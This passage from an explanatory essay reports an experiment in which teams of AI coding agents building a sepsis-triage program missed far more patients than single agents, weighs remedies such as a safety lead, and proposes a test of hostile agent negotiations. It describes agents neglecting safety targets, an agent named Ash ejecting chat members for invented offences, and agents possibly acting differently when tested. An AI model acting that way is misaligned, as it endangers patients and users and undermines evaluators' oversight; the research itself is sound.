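In the most detailed experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them to meet the first target. That meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each, an average of at least $1,445. The researchers compared how a single agent and a team made this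 trade-off. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, and the coders could not message one another.

The teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, but about 1 point for the older Sonnet 4.6. Coders on teams kept to their own part of the program, so they were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients, or fix it when they did notice. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams.

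Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that safety was its personal responsibility, or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager, did not reliably help either. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

Naming one coder as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, was the most effective single measure, though it worked unevenly for two of the five models. A safety specification, written and shared by the manager before dividing up the work, helped modestly by itself. It seems to have made the coders more cautious without making them test more. Combining the two measures was the most reliable approach and brought teams back to roughly the level of a single agent. The combination also did best on a news recommender, although it only partly closed the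 gap for Opus 4.6.

Quarrels may plausibly be neglected in the same way. Several agents may see one colleague abusing another, and each may treat it as outside its job. A designated agent with the power to separate them might act when bystanders don't. Mutual critique looks even less promising for quarrels than for neglected problems, because a harsh review can start a quarrel.

An agent with that much power is itself a risk. Ash removed members from its chat server for invented offences, and a lead that could change any file could do more damage. The arrangement also requires someone who can appoint the lead. The café and the shop have no common manager, so whoever runs the marketplace where their agents meet would have to do it.

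### A test developers could run

Developers rarely test for hostility, so they have little evidence on which of these measures work against it. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in the reports companies publish with their models, apart from some basic capability tests for Opus 5.

A direct test could begin with two versions of one message. In the grinder sale, the neutral version might be "$350 is too low. I can do $440." The hostile version would be "Only an idiot would offer $350. I can do $440." Both agents would then write freely for 30 or 40 turns. The price and the information are the same in both versions, and the owners' limits still overlap, so any difference between the resulting exchanges must come from the wording or from chance.

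The tester would pair each model with a copy of itself and with models from several other developers, because a model that stays calm with its copy might still escalate with one that reacts more strongly to hostility. Both agents would also need ways to do harm, such as cancelling orders, disputing payments and blocking the other's account, and ways to leave the exchange or call a person.

Scoring would cover the tone of every reply, the final price, whether the agents reached a deal and which tools they used. Tone alone would not be enough, because a model that insults its rival and then agrees on $415 has done less harm than one that politely cancels all the rival's orders.

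If harmful actions occurred in 1% of neutral conversations and 3% of hostile ones, such a test would need about 770 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Even if no harmful actions occurred in 300 conversations, the true rate could still be about 1%.

Some conversations should include a rude agent that is right, such as a reviewer that calls a colleague useless but correctly points out a security flaw. Others should include a polite but fraudulent agent. The tester could then repeat the conversations with a turn limit, a form or a safety lead in place, and count both the quarrels prevented and the valid warnings and good deals lost.

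Agents may behave better or worse if they realise they are being tested. Mowshowitz quotes a rule in the new Model Spec that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real even in an apparent simulation, unless told otherwise. Testers could make some versions of the marketplace more obviously artificial than others and compare how the agents behave.

Much of the software already exists. Srinivasan and colleagues have released magelab, a program that lets researchers set each agent's model, role, tools and contacts in a single file. So far, it works directly only with Anthropic's agent software, so testing a Claude model against a GPT or Gemini model would require extending it.
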